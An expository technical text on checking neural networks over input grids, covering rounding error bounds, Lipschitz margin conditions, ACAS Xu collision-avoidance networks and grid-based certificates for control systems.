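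Running counts extend to more inputs by adding and subtracting the counts at the corners of a box, which takes four reads for two inputs and 32 for five. However, one must fix the condition before computing the counts. The counts above work for the limit 5 but not for 6, whereas the tree of maxima works for any limit. Each condition needs its own count at every grid point, which takes 3.4 megabytes at 4 bytes per count. Storing counts for each of the five possible winning advisories would double the size of the table.

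Neither index helps much for property 9. A tree block that combines two values of every input never fits inside S_P, which contains only one heading. Running counts would replace 90 reads with 32 and save a few microseconds at most. Indexes are useful for large regions in large tables, but only if the region is a box or a union of a few boxes.

### Storing the outputs or running the network again

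Instead of storing a table or using a verifier, one can run the network on the relevant grid points for each query and store nothing. For property 9, this took 0.002 seconds. Even if reading stored entries were instant, it would take 192 such queries to make up for the time spent building the small network's table, and 433 for the large network's.

Those numbers depend on the fixed overhead of starting each computation. If we ignore it, building the table takes N network runs, and answering a query without the table takes one run for each point the query covers. The table therefore saves runs once the queries have covered more than N points in total. A query that covers the whole grid reaches N by itself, so the table saves runs from the second query on. With 90 points per query, the total reaches N after about 9,600 queries.

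An engineer who knows all the properties beforehand doesn't need to store the table, even for large queries. Jia and Rinard point out that a single pass over the grid can test every property at each point as soon as the network computes its output there. Checking ten certification rules therefore requires the 0.384 or 0.866 seconds of computation but not the 17 megabytes of storage.

Storing the table makes sense when people will have questions later, for example when an investigator wants to know why a simulated encounter went wrong and chooses each question based on the last answer. It also helps when each network run takes a long time, either because the network is large or because the outputs have to come from slow flight hardware. At one millisecond per run, a grid of 120 million points takes 33 hours, and nobody would want to repeat that just to check a forgotten property. Recomputing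 takes far longer still if each entry holds a proof about a whole cell instead of one output.

### After retraining

Retraining changes the network's weights, and changing one weight can alter the output at any grid point. The old table doesn't show which entries are still right, so the engineer has to rerun the whole grid and rebuild the indexes. Spot checks can reveal that a table is out of date, but they can't confirm that the unchecked entries are still right. Changing the numerical library or processor also requires a new table.

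A verifier's proofs also stop applying when the network is retrained. But the verifier repeats only the queries the engineer asks again, while the whole table has to be rebuilt, which saves time only if there are enough queries on the new version to make up for the building time. If a team retrains every hour and checks ten small properties each time, running the network on the relevant points takes about 0.02 seconds per version, while building a table takes at least 0.384 seconds. The team would do better to build the table once, for the version it intends to release.

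Because the system is split into 35 networks, engineers who retrain one have to rebuild only its 17-megabyte table and can keep the other 34. To avoid using an outdated table, they can store a checksum of the weights and the program with each table and compare it with the current checksum before every query.

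## How much accuracy does a given grid spacing lose?

At a given input, the difference between the snapped network's output and the original's depends on how steeply the original's output changes and how far away the nearest grid point is.

### Using the nearest grid point

Suppose the original network f has a Lipschitz constant L. Then moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. Rounding moves an input by at most the covering radius r, so

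|f(x) − f(q(x))| ≤ L·r.

With one input, r is half the spacing. If L = 10, a spacing of 0.1 allows an error of up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and a spacing of 0.02 allows up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. To keep the error within ε, the spacing must be at most 2ε/L. Halving ε doubles the number of grid values for every input, which makes a table with five inputs 32 times as large.

L and r must use the same measure of distance. If the inputs have different units, it is easier to give each input its own constant Lᵢ and spacing hᵢ. Rounding one input at a time then gives a total error of at most

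L₁h₁/2 + L₂h₂/2 + … + L_d h_d/2.

For example, suppose a score changes by at most 0.001 per foot of distance and 2 per radian of angle. With spacings of 1,000 feet and 0.157 radians, rounding to the nearest grid point changes the score by up to 0.5 from distance and up to 0.157 from angle, so a finer distance grid would help more.

No other way of estimating outputs from the same table can improve this guarantee. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) defines a method's worst-case error as its largest error over all functions in a given class. Take the class of functions with L = 10, a spacing of 0.1, and a table in which every output is zero. Halfway between two neighboring grid points, a function with this table could equal 0.5 or −0.5. Any estimate at that point is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for some function in the class, and using the output at the nearest grid point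 has a worst-case error of exactly 0.5.

For some stored values, other methods can be more accurate than using the nearest grid point. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) gives the best rule for Lipschitz functions: answer halfway between the highest and lowest values the function could have at that input. If two neighbouring outputs in the example above are 0 and 1, the function must rise at its maximum slope of 10 all the way between them. The rule therefore gives the exact value everywhere between the two points, while the nearest grid point is wrong by up to 0.5.

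The table doesn't determine L, but it does give a lower bound on the largest rounding error. If two neighbouring outputs in the table differ by D, the original network's output at the border between their cells differs from at least one of them by D/2 or more. Rounding therefore changes the output by about D/2 or more somewhere near that border.

### Interpolating between grid points

Linear interpolation joins neighbouring outputs with a straight line. For a smooth function of one input, its error is at most

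M·h²/8,

where M is the largest size of the second derivative, which measures how sharply the function bends. *The biases caused by interpolated table models* (2026), a paper on X-ray astronomy, derives the formula behind this limit:

1. Let e be the interpolation error between neighbouring grid points a and b, and pick a point x between them.
2. Subtract from e a multiple of w(t) = (t − a)(t − b), chosen so that the result is zero at x. It is also zero at a and b, because both e and w are zero there.
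3. A smooth function with three zeros has a slope with at least two zeros, and so a second derivative with at least one. Call that point ξ.
4. The straight line has no second derivative and that of w is 2, so e(x) = ½·f″(ξ)·(x − a)(x − b).

The product (x − a)(x − b) is largest in absolute value halfway between the grid points, where that value is h²/4, and this gives the limit.

With d inputs, multilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the outputs at the 2ᵈ corners of a grid box (the box between neighbouring grid points, not a cell). *A Grid-Rate Condition for Valid Uniform Inference* (2026) gives the error limit as d·M·h²/8, where M now bounds the size of the second derivatives along each input, and credits it to Weiser and Zarantonello (1988).

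Luxen (2026), in *Implementation Note 2*, gives an example from colour printing that shows how much interpolation can reduce error. A table with 17 grid values per input converts red, green and blue values into amounts of four inks. For one colour, the exact amounts are 0, 40.00, 70.00 and 21.57%. Interpolation gives 0, 40.06, 70.04 and 21.57%, so its largest error is 0.06 percentage points. The nearest grid point, whose values Luxen also lists, would give 0, 38.46, 69.23 and 18.75%, with a largest error of 2.82 percentage points.

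A ReLU network, however, is not smooth. Its linear pieces meet at kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. The second derivative is zero within a piece and does not exist at a kink. Interpolation is exact only in grid boxes without a kink, so ignoring the kinks and setting M to zero would wrongly imply that it is exact everywhere.

For one input and one kink, if the slope changes by J, the interpolation error is at most J·h/4. It reaches that value when the kink lies halfway between two grid points. With any number of kinks, the error is still at most L·h/2, the same limit as for the nearest grid point. The sum of Lᵢhᵢ/2 also remains valid for multilinear interpolation with several inputs. The following table compares the limits for two functions with L = 10, the smooth function sin(10x) and the kinked function 10·max(0, x − 0.05):

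| Spacing | Nearest grid point, either function | Interpolation, smooth function | Interpolation, kinked function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Making the grid five times finer cuts the error limit by a factor of 25 for the smooth function but only by a factor of five for the kinked one. The average error of a ReLU network can fall faster than its worst error, because on a fine enough grid most boxes contain no kink.

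Interpolation complicates verification because the system then produces outputs that are not in the table. Some properties that hold at every corner of a grid box also hold inside it. For example, if "strong left" has the best score at every corner, it also has the best score in any weighted average of those corners. But a rule such as "either strong left or strong right must have the best score" can hold at every corner and fail in between, because averaging can give a third advisory the best score. Interpolation also takes more computation, because a network with five inputs has to run at 32 corners instead of one point. Luxen's method reduces this by splitting each box into tetrahedra, so three inputs need four corners instead of eight. The same idea would need six corners instead of 32 for five inputs.

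### Wrong scores and wrong decisions

An aircraft acts on the advisory with the best score, so score errors matter mainly when they change which advisory that is. As with batching errors, an advisory stays ahead if it leads by more than 2L·r, twice the largest score error. Only inputs with a smaller lead can get a different advisory, and these lie near a decision boundary, where two advisories tie for the best score.

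Suppose a network with one input switches from "weak left" to "strong left" at x = 0.53, and the grid spacing is 0.1. The snapped network switches at 0.55, the border between the cells around 0.5 and 0.6, so the two networks disagree only between 0.53 and 0.55. Halving the spacing roughly halves the share of inputs on which they disagree. But if the original network gives an advisory only between 0.52 and 0.58, the snapped network never gives it, because no grid point lies in that range.

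When the systems disagree, the snapped network's choice scores at most 2L·r below the best choice, as measured by the original network. Such a small difference can still matter in some situations. For example, when an intruder is straight ahead, left and right may score almost equally. Either may work if the aircraft sticks to it, but switching between them wastes time.

Errors from training show how much the two measures can differ. The large network that Julian and colleagues trained in 2016 had a different top advisory from the lookup table at only about 2% of the grid points, but it ranked the five advisories in a different order at 37.94%. They had trained it to preserve the top advisory, so rounding may not preserve it as well.

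When a system combines scores from several points, a moderate error in an advisory's score at one point can affect the result even if that advisory doesn't have the best score there. ACAS Xu's sensors are imperfect, so the system considers several possible positions of the intruder, weights the scores at each, and picks the advisory with the best total. It can also add up scores for several intruders.

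### Jumps at cell borders

The original network's scores change gradually, while the snapped network's scores stay constant within each cell and jump at the border. With L = 10 and a spacing of 0.1, the scores on either side of a border are within 0.5 of the original network's score there, so the jump can be as large as 1.

A speed of 124.9 feet per second, for example, rounds to 100, while 125.1 rounds to 150, so a change of 0.2 in the measurement changes the network's input by 50. If sensor noise moves the measured speed back and forth across 125, the system alternates between two sets of scores, and possibly between two advisories. The original network can also alternate between advisories when its input is close to a decision boundary. Rounding moves these boundaries to cell borders and increases the difference between the scores on either side. Averaging over several possible positions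 makes the jumps smaller, because the positions can fall in different cells.

A simulated near-collision in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* shows how a jump in the input might matter, although the simulation used the original networks without rounding. The angle to an intruder directly behind the aircraft can be written as either −π or π, which the networks receive as very different numbers. A few seconds before the near-collision, the angle wrapped from −π to π and the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right". The paper calls this discontinuity a strong candidate for the root cause.

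### What the spacing means for an aircraft

The grid that Jia and Rinard used has 41 angles, 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction to an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. An error of 4.5 degrees shifts the intruder sideways by about 3,900 feet at a distance of 50,000 feet, and by about 390 feet at 5,000 feet. Julian and Kochenderfer define a near mid-air collision as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The sideways shift can exceed 500 feet when the intruder is more than about 6,400 feet away.

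The other inputs add their own errors:

| Input | Largest rounding error | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Angle to the intruder | 4.5 degrees | 390 feet sideways at a distance of 5,000 feet |
| Intruder's heading | 4.5 degrees | 160 feet off its path after 10 seconds at 200 feet per second |
| Either speed, between 50 and 200 | 25 feet per second | 250 feet too far or too short after 10 seconds |
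| Intruder's speed, below 50 | 50 feet per second | A hovering intruder counts as one flying at 50 feet per second |
| Distance, between 5,000 and 7,000 feet | 1,000 feet | An intruder at almost 6,000 feet counts as one at 5,000 feet |

The effect of these input errors on the advisory depends on how close the situation is to a decision boundary. The system also rounds again every second as the encounter develops.

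Because the grid uses angles and distances, its points lie closer together near the aircraft, where precision matters most. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* instead rounds the intruder's relative position to squares. With squares 500 feet wide, the position error is at most about 354 feet at any distance. But covering the networks' full range of 60,760 feet takes about 46,000 squares, whereas Jia and Rinard's 32 distances and 41 angles make only 1,312 combinations. According to the paper, rounding usually reduces performance slightly, but its experiments test for collisions and don't measure that loss.

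### What the accuracy figures measure

Jia and Rinard report a policy accuracy of 96.87% for their small network and 98.54% for the large one. Policy accuracy is the share of lookup table entries where the network and the table recommend the same advisory, with every entry counting equally.

The figures measure how well the networks learned the table, not the loss from rounding. Every table entry is a grid point, so the original and snapped networks would score exactly the same on this test, even on a very coarse grid.

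One could measure the loss from rounding by drawing inputs from the whole space, including between grid points, and counting how often f(x) and f(q(x)) give different advisories. At the speed Jia and Rinard measured for the small network, a million comparisons would take about a second. Inputs drawn from realistic encounters would be more informative than uniformly random ones, most of which need no manoeuvre.

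### Evidence from simulated encounters

Jia and Rinard instead rely on simulations by Julian and colleagues to argue that rounding is accurate enough. These simulations compared the lookup table, read at the nearest grid point, with neural networks that received unrounded inputs. The initial test used 1.5 million encounters. After changing the table to reduce interrupted alerts, the researchers ran another 10 million encounters with the 45 small networks:

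| Simulated system | Probability of a near mid-air collision | Probability of an alert | Probability of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table, nearest grid point | 0.0001546 | 0.555 | 0.0074 |
| Single large network | 0.0001272 | 0.531 | 0.0069 |
| Updated table, nearest grid point | 0.0001472 | 0.671 | 0.0270 |
| Small networks, final version | 0.0001451 | 0.651 | 0.0314 |

In the first test, the table had about 22% more near-collisions than the network. In the later test, the difference was only 1.4%, and the networks reversed turns more often. Julian and colleagues attribute the networks' advantage to better interpolation between grid points. In one encounter, the network alerted the aircraft seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision.

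But the networks also change the scores at the grid points, so rounding is not the only difference between the systems. An earlier version of the small networks also used unrounded inputs, yet its near-collision probability was 0.0001846, about 25% higher than the updated table's. Training errors can therefore outweigh any gain from interpolation.

The simulations show that reading a table at the nearest grid point can work about as well as a continuous network. This makes Jia and Rinard's argument plausible, but their system has both the rounding of a table and the training errors of a network, which the simulations did not test together. Their grid is also coarser, with about a third as many points per network as the table that Julian and colleagues used. A direct test would run the same network through the same encounters with and without rounding.

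### Uneven grids

The limit L·r uses the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so an evenly spaced grid has more points than necessary if the function is steep only in a small part of that space. Suppose a function on the range from 0 to 1 has a slope of up to 100 in one tenth of the range and up to 1 elsewhere, and the error must be at most 0.05. An even grid needs a spacing of 0.001 throughout, or 1,000 intervals. An uneven grid can use a spacing of 0.001 in the steep part and 0.1 elsewhere, for a total of 100 + 9 = 109 intervals.

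ACAS Xu has such steep regions. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021), which combines neural networks with parts of the lookup tables, reports that the cost of an advisory can climb quickly from 0 to 15,000 when the intruder is less than 5,000 feet away. Decision boundaries are also more common at close range. Beyond 10,000 feet, about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict". Below 5,000 feet, only 15% are, and most of the rest are strong left or right turns.

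The distance grid in HorizontalCAS follows this pattern. It has points at 500 and 510 feet, right at the limit for a near mid-air collision, but none between 5,000 and 7,000 feet. An even grid with 10-foot spacing up to 56,000 feet would need 5,601 distances instead of 32, making the table 175 times as large.

Steep scores do not always require a finer grid. If all five scores rise together as the intruder approaches, rounding the distance causes large errors in the scores but does not change the leading advisory. An engineer who cares only about decisions should use the differences between the scores to place grid points where the leading advisory changes. A table cannot add points only in those places, however, because each extra distance adds a point for every combination of the other four inputs. On Jia and Rinard's grid, that means 26,896 more points, including many where the scores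 are flat.

No grid spacing removes the error at a true jump. The ACAS Xu table adds a penalty to "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight. At the edge of the penalised region, the score drops from about zero to −15 or lower. A finer grid narrows the strip of inputs that can be rounded across this edge, but any input that is rounded across it still gets a score that is wrong by the whole penalty. A ReLU network has no true jumps, so it can only approximate this one with a very steep slope.

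Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output, using a formula for how close the aircraft would pass. This can also work with a snapped network. If the formula uses the rounded inputs, every final score is still in the table, but the edge of the penalty moves to the nearest cell borders. If it uses the exact inputs, the edge stays in the right place, but each cell the edge crosses has two possible sets of scores, and the check has to cover both.

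## What do grid points prove about the inputs between them?

The outputs at the grid points alone prove nothing about the original network at any other input. Combined with a limit on how fast the network's output can change, they can prove a property for every input if they satisfy it by a large enough margin.

### A spike that the grid misses

A finer grid can miss a spike just as the whole-number grid in the first section did. For inputs between 0 and 1, a spacing of 0.01 and the same property, that the output never exceeds 1, an example is

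f(x) = 25,000·max(0, x − 0.501) − 50,000·max(0, x − 0.505) + 25,000·max(0, x − 0.509)

The output climbs from zero at 0.501 to 100 at 0.505 and is back at zero by 0.509, so every stored output is zero.

A grid with spacing 0.005 has a point at 0.505 and exposes this spike, but it misses a narrower one that fits between its points. In any finite grid, three units with weights H/w, −2H/w and H/w can produce a spike of height H and half-width w between any two neighbouring points a distance h apart, provided w is less than h/2.

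An engineer can also add a spike to a useful network by placing the three units beside the first layer and carrying their sum through each later layer with one extra unit. This works because a ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged. The enlarged network has the same table as the original, so no procedure that uses only the table can distinguish the two, even when one satisfies the property and the other violates it.

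When a network has several inputs, a spike along one of them can extend across every value of the others. The grid that Jia and Rinard used has no points at distances between 5,000 and 7,000 feet. Adding three units to the network could change the advisory for every intruder between 5,100 and 6,900 feet away, at every angle, heading and speed, without changing any table entry. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce anything so extreme, but those networks are trained only on grid points, so training doesn't directly constrain the outputs in between.

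The spike does need a steep slope. To reach a height of 100 between two grid points 0.01 apart, the output must change by more than 20,000 per unit of input. If we know the output never changes that fast, we can rule out the spike.

### The margin condition

The margin m at a grid point is how far its output is from violating the property. If the output must not exceed 1 and the stored output is 0.9, the margin is 0.1. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the original network and r the covering radius, both for the same measure of distance. Then the property holds for every input in the region P if

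m > L·r

at every grid point in S_P, the set of grid points to which inputs in the region round.

To prove this for the property f(x) ≤ c, take any input x in the region and let g be its nearest grid point. The distance between them is at most r, so f(x) is at most f(g) + L·r. The margin at g, c − f(g), exceeds L·r, so f(x) < f(g) + (c − f(g)) = c.

With L = 10 and a smallest margin of 0.1, the condition is 10·r < 0.1, so r must be below 0.01. In the maximum norm, r is h/2, so the spacing h must be below 0.02. If L = 10 refers to Euclidean distance and the network has two inputs, r is h√2/2, so h must be below about 0.014.

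For the spike, L is 25,000 and r is 0.005, so the condition requires a margin above 125. The stored margins are all 1, so the test is inconclusive. A margin of 1 would be enough only if the grid spacing were below 0.00008, and a grid that fine would include about a hundred points where the output exceeds 1.

The test has three possible results. If every margin exceeds L·r, the property is true. If a grid point inside the region violates it, the property is false. Otherwise, some margins are positive but too small, and the engineer needs a finer grid or a better value of L. If the property holds with a margin of at least m₀ at every input, any grid spacing below 2m₀/L in the maximum norm will prove it.

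With one input, the test can be made slightly less strict by using the grid points on both sides. If two adjacent grid points have margins m₁ and m₂, the property holds between them whenever the average of the two margins exceeds L·h/2. With L = 10 and a spacing of 0.02, margins of 0.05 and 0.2 pass this test, although 0.05 fails the simple one.

An engineer who has stored the scores can run the test without running the network again. If an index holds the smallest margin in each block, one comparison tests the whole block. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. If rounding can change any output by up to e, the margin must exceed L·r + 2e, because the error can affect both the stored output and the output at x.

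A grid that suits a lookup table may be much too coarse for this test. The ACAS Xu costs mentioned earlier climb from 0 to 15,000 within 5,000 feet, so their slope is at least 3 per foot somewhere. Where the grid distances are 1,000 feet apart, an input can be 500 feet from the nearest grid point, and a single limit of 3 per foot allows each score to change by 1,500 over that distance. An advisory would have to lead by more than 3,000 to pass, even ignoring the other four inputs.

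### Classifiers and the nearest misclassified input

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, apply the same idea to classifiers, which give each class a confidence and choose the highest. They give every class its own Lipschitz constant. Suppose the network chooses class a at a grid point. Elsewhere in the cell, the confidence in a can be lower by at most L_a·r, and the confidence in another class b can be higher by at most L_b·r. The network therefore prefers a to b throughout the cell if

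confidence in a − confidence in b > (L_a + L_b)·r.

In Euclidean distance, r is half the diagonal of a cell, so the diagonal must be shorter than twice the confidence gap divided by L_a + L_b.

The condition has to hold for every other class, and the class with the second-highest confidence doesn't always set the tightest limit on the spacing. Suppose the confidences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with Lipschitz constants of 3, 2 and 4. For the second class, r must be below 0.5/5 = 0.1, but for the third it must be below 0.6/7, or about 0.086.

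Wu and colleagues use the grid to estimate how far a given input is from the nearest misclassified one, a distance they call the maximum safe radius. Let R be the distance to the nearest misclassified grid point. The true distance can't be larger than R, because that grid point is itself a misclassified input. On a fine enough grid, it can't be smaller by more than half a cell diagonal:

R − r ≤ true distance ≤ R.

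The lower limit follows from the cell condition. Suppose a misclassified input lies closer than R − r. Its nearest grid point is at most r further away, so that grid point is closer than R and the network classifies it correctly. If that grid point satisfies the cell condition, the network classifies its whole cell correctly, which contradicts the assumption. With two inputs and a spacing of 0.1, r is half the cell's diagonal, or about 0.07, so if the nearest misclassified grid point is 0.5 away, the nearest misclassified input is between 0.43 and 0.5 away.

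This argument requires the condition to hold at every grid point closer than R. The last grid points before the decision boundary often fail it, because the top two classes are nearly tied there. The engineer can then treat failing points as misclassified. If R′ is the distance to the nearest grid point that is misclassified or fails the condition, no misclassified input lies closer than R′ − r. This estimate is more cautious, but it doesn't assume that the points near the boundary meet the condition.

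Wu and colleagues work mainly with images, which have far too many inputs for a full grid, so they search the grid as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and the other changes it. They don't compute the Lipschitz constant L, because a tight value is hard to estimate. They assume that one exists and fix the size of each change in advance. The guarantee for a particular network then depends on whether each change is small enough for that network's true Lipschitz constants.

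### Why safe values of L are often too large

Finding the smallest valid L for a neural network is computationally intractable in general. The usual way to get a safe value is to limit each layer separately and multiply the results, and this can overshoot badly. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs and two hidden units:

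u = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)
v = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = u + 2v

Distance here means the total change across all coordinates. If x₁ changes by 1, u and v change by at most 4 + 1 = 5 in total. If one hidden unit changes by 1, y changes by at most 2. Multiplying these bounds gives L = 5 × 2 = 10.

That product multiplies the change in u by 2, although u's weight in the output is only 1. Badings and colleagues fix this with weighted norms, which scale each hidden unit according to its effect on the later layers. A change of 1 in x₁ then contributes at most 4 × 1 through u and 1 × 2 through v, so L = 6.

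Writing max(0, z) as z/2 + |z|/2 improves the value again. With z in place of max(0, z), the two layers merge into the linear function 2x₁ + x₂, whose limit is only 2 because the contributions of 4 and −2 to the coefficient of x₁ partly cancel. With |z| instead, the limit is still 6. The average of the two limits, 4, is valid for the original network. No smaller value is valid, because near x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the output is 4x₁ − x₂, which changes by 4 per unit of x₁.

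For a network with two inputs, the covering radius in this measure of distance equals the grid spacing. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires a spacing below 0.01 when L = 10, but below 0.025 is enough when L = 4. The coarser grid has about a sixth as many points.

The gap is harder to close for trained networks. Badings and colleagues compared their method with LipBaB, a slower program that keeps improving its limits and can eventually find the exact constant. These are averages over up to ten networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units:

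| Network | Fast method | LipBaB, up to ten minutes | Lower limit on the true constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, linear system with a hard layout | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Controller, simple linear system | 2.56 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| Certificate, pendulum | 120.06 | 81.23 | 66.78 |
| Certificate, simple linear system | 39.14 | 56.91 | 5.63 |

In the first row, LipBaB found the exact constant, and the fast method's value is almost twice as large. In the last row, the fast method's value may be up to seven times too large, which with two inputs would mean about 48 times as many grid points as necessary. Badings and colleagues still prefer the fast method for their purpose. It takes 0.2 milliseconds once compiled, while LipBaB usually needs more than 100 seconds to find a better value, much longer than the 20 seconds or so that one pass over their grid takes.

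### Estimating L from samples

The margin condition needs L to be an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Sampling many pairs of inputs, dividing the difference in outputs by the distance between the inputs, and taking the largest result gives only a lower bound. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) suggests this estimate for controllers whose constant is hard to compute, and notes this limitation.

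The spike can make the estimate far too low. About 1.6% of random pairs include a point on it, so a sample of a thousand pairs will almost certainly include such a pair. But the other point is usually far away, which lowers the slope between them. The points 0.505 and 0.2, for example, give a slope of 100/0.305, or about 328, when the true constant is 25,000. If the spike were a billionth of a unit wide, there would be a 99.8% chance that none of a million random pairs included a point on it.

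Using an L estimated from sampled slopes means assuming that those slopes represent all the others. The margin condition was meant to avoid this kind of assumption about the sampled outputs. The estimate can still help an engineer choose a first grid spacing, or show that a claimed value of L is too small.

### Local constants and adaptive grids

The proof of the margin condition compares each input only with the nearest grid point, so L needs to be valid only inside the cell around that point. If each cell has its own constant, small margins are enough where the output changes slowly. In the network with hidden units u and v, only v is active near x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, so the output there is 2x₂ − 2x₁ and L = 2 is enough. To find such a constant, a program has to work out which units can switch on or off within the cell. Once it has done that, it may do better to bound the output over the cell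 directly, which the next section covers.

A program can also adapt the grid to the margins. Badings and colleagues give each grid point its own cell size and start with a coarse grid. If a point violates the property, the program stops refining, because a finer grid cannot help. If the point satisfies the property but its margin is too small for its cell, the program splits the cell. It can use the margin to choose the size of the new cells. For example, a margin of 0.03 with L = 10 supports a radius just under 0.003, so the program can go straight to about that size instead of halving the cell repeatedly. It doesn't need to recheck cells that have already passed.

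Splitting a cell requires new runs of the network, because the original table has no outputs for the new points. Once the cells differ in size, a simple formula can no longer find a table entry from its position in the grid, so the program has to store the cells in a tree or a list.

### Decision boundaries

Some true properties fail the margin test on every grid. Suppose the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong left" at x = 0.53, and the property is that no other advisory scores higher than "strong left" from 0.53 onwards. The two scores are equal at 0.53. If each score has a Lipschitz constant of L, "strong left" can lead by at most 2L·r at the grid point nearest to the boundary, but the test requires a lead of more than 2L·r.

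A finer grid narrows the uncertified strip but does not remove it. Suppose L = 10 for each score and the lead of "strong left" actually grows by 4 per unit of distance beyond the boundary. In the maximum norm, the test requires a lead of more than 10h, which the network reaches only beyond 2.5h from the boundary. The strip is therefore about 0.05 wide at a spacing of 0.02 and about 0.005 wide at a spacing of 0.002. Either way, it is two or three grid points wide, and those points fail the test. With five inputs, the boundary is a four-dimensional surface, so halving the spacing multiplies the number of failing points by about 16. An adaptive program would keep splitting these cells forever unless the engineer sets a minimum size.

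The simplest solution is to weaken the property slightly. If the lead keeps growing, "strong left from 0.6 onwards" passes with a spacing of 0.02, because the lead at 0.6 is 0.28 and the test requires more than 0.2. Another solution is to allow either advisory near the boundary. The margin is then the better of the two scores minus the best of the other three, and it can stay large where "weak left" and "strong left" tie.

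Many safety rules forbid one output without specifying which other output to choose. The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead forbids "clear of conflict" but allows a turn in either direction, so a tie between left and right doesn't affect the margin by which the rule holds. Property 9 is stricter because it requires "strong left" throughout a box. A fine enough grid can prove it if "strong left" beats every other advisory throughout the box, but not if it ties with another anywhere inside.

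### Certificates for control systems

Control engineers use the margin test to prove how a system behaves over time. They look for a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system. If V falls at every step, the system has to approach its target. Engineers use such certificates to prove stability, and related ones, called barrier functions, to prove that a system never enters an unsafe region. In recent work, V is often a neural network trained for the purpose.

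The fall in V has to hold at infinitely many states, so the engineer checks it at grid points and requires a margin. The calculation of L has to cover the whole step. If two states differ by a distance τ, the controller's outputs differ by at most L_π·τ, where L_π is its Lipschitz constant. The physical system turns these differences into a difference between the next states, and V turns that into a difference in value. With separate constants L_x and L_u for the system's response to the state and to the controller, the required margin is

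τ·K, where K = L_V·(L_x + L_u·L_π).

At a point where the system comes to rest, V can't fall further, so the margin disappears just as it does at a decision boundary. Badings and colleagues avoid this by requiring V to fall only outside a target region. They prove that, with at least a given probability, a system with random disturbances reaches the target without first entering an unsafe region. They credit Lechner and colleagues with applying the grid test to stability in 2022.

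The test is harder to pass when the certificate must guarantee a high probability. In the older form of the certificate, V is at most 1 at the start and falls on average at each step. If V is at least 10,000 throughout the unsafe region, the chance of ever reaching it is at most 1 in 10,000. But a function that climbs from 1 to 10,000 over a short distance has a very large Lipschitz constant. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to climb from 0 to about 9.2.

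In one example, the logarithm is 5 at a particular state, where the exponential function has a slope of about 148. Its steepest slope in the relevant range is 10,000. Checking the condition on the logarithmic scale uses the local slope instead of the steepest one, which allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

Even so, the required margins are large. For the pendulum at 99.9999%, the average constants that Badings and colleagues report give a K of about 690. At their starting τ of 0.01, the logarithm of V would have to fall by almost 7 in a single step to pass, although it need only rise by 13.8 in total from the start to the unsafe region. Reducing τ to 0.001 lowers the required fall to 0.7. Without local splitting of cells, the entire grid would have to be that fine.

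Mulagaleti and Del Prete use fewer grid points by taking the shape of the barrier function into account. Their function is negative inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and they need to show that a system inside the set never leaves. Near the edge, a small rise in the function could take the system out, but deep inside there is room for a larger rise, so the grid can be coarser. They divide the set into layers and calculate the allowed radius for each. In their example, the radius is about 0.003 at the edge and 0.04 in the innermost layer. This reduces the number of points from 2,788,210 to 273,676, and the check takes 15 seconds on a laptop. Because the two Lipschitz constants in the example are estimates, the result is a proof only if neither is too low.

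They also describe a version with random points. If a million random points all pass, a standard statistical bound implies with 99.9% confidence that less than 0.002% of the region fails. In a square with sides of length 1, a failing set that small can't contain a disc with a radius above about 0.0024. Every state away from the edges is therefore within about that distance of one that passes, and the margin condition can use this distance as r. A regular grid with a million points would have a radius of 0.0007 and wouldn't need a confidence level. The random version still requires a valid L.

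In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the grid to construct a certificate as well as to check it. When a new obstacle appears, they keep the old certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, they reuse the hidden layers of an existing certificate and look for new weights for the last layer. Every condition at a grid point is linear in those weights, so a linear program can find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

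The required margin depends on the Lipschitz constant of the finished certificate, which is unknown until the weights are chosen. Lv and colleagues therefore cap the sum of the weights' absolute values, so that the cap, the grid spacing and the constants of the other components determine the margin before the program starts. If no suitable weights exist, the method also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both networks inside the box.

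The experiments covered four systems with five new obstacles each. Repairs took between 10.9 and 932 seconds, and the linear program was enough for 15 of the 20 obstacles. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded in only three cases, which took 1,114 to 1,516 seconds, and did not finish within two hours in the other 17.

The table below compares the three papers. The cell counts for Badings and colleagues follow from their starting grids and leave out later splits:

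| Work | State variables | Grid | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | 2 | 19,600 to 90,000 cells at the start | 42 to 175 seconds at 99.9999%, including training |
| Badings and colleagues | 3 | About 422,000 cells at the start | 454 seconds at 99.9999% for one system; 400 seconds at 99.99% for the other |
| Badings and colleagues | 4 | About 1.3 million cells at the start | Up to 90 minutes at 99.99%, with success in 5 of 10 runs |
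| Mulagaleti and Del Prete | 2 | 273,676 points | 15 seconds for one check |
| Lv and colleagues | Varies | Not reported | 10.9 to 932 seconds per repair |

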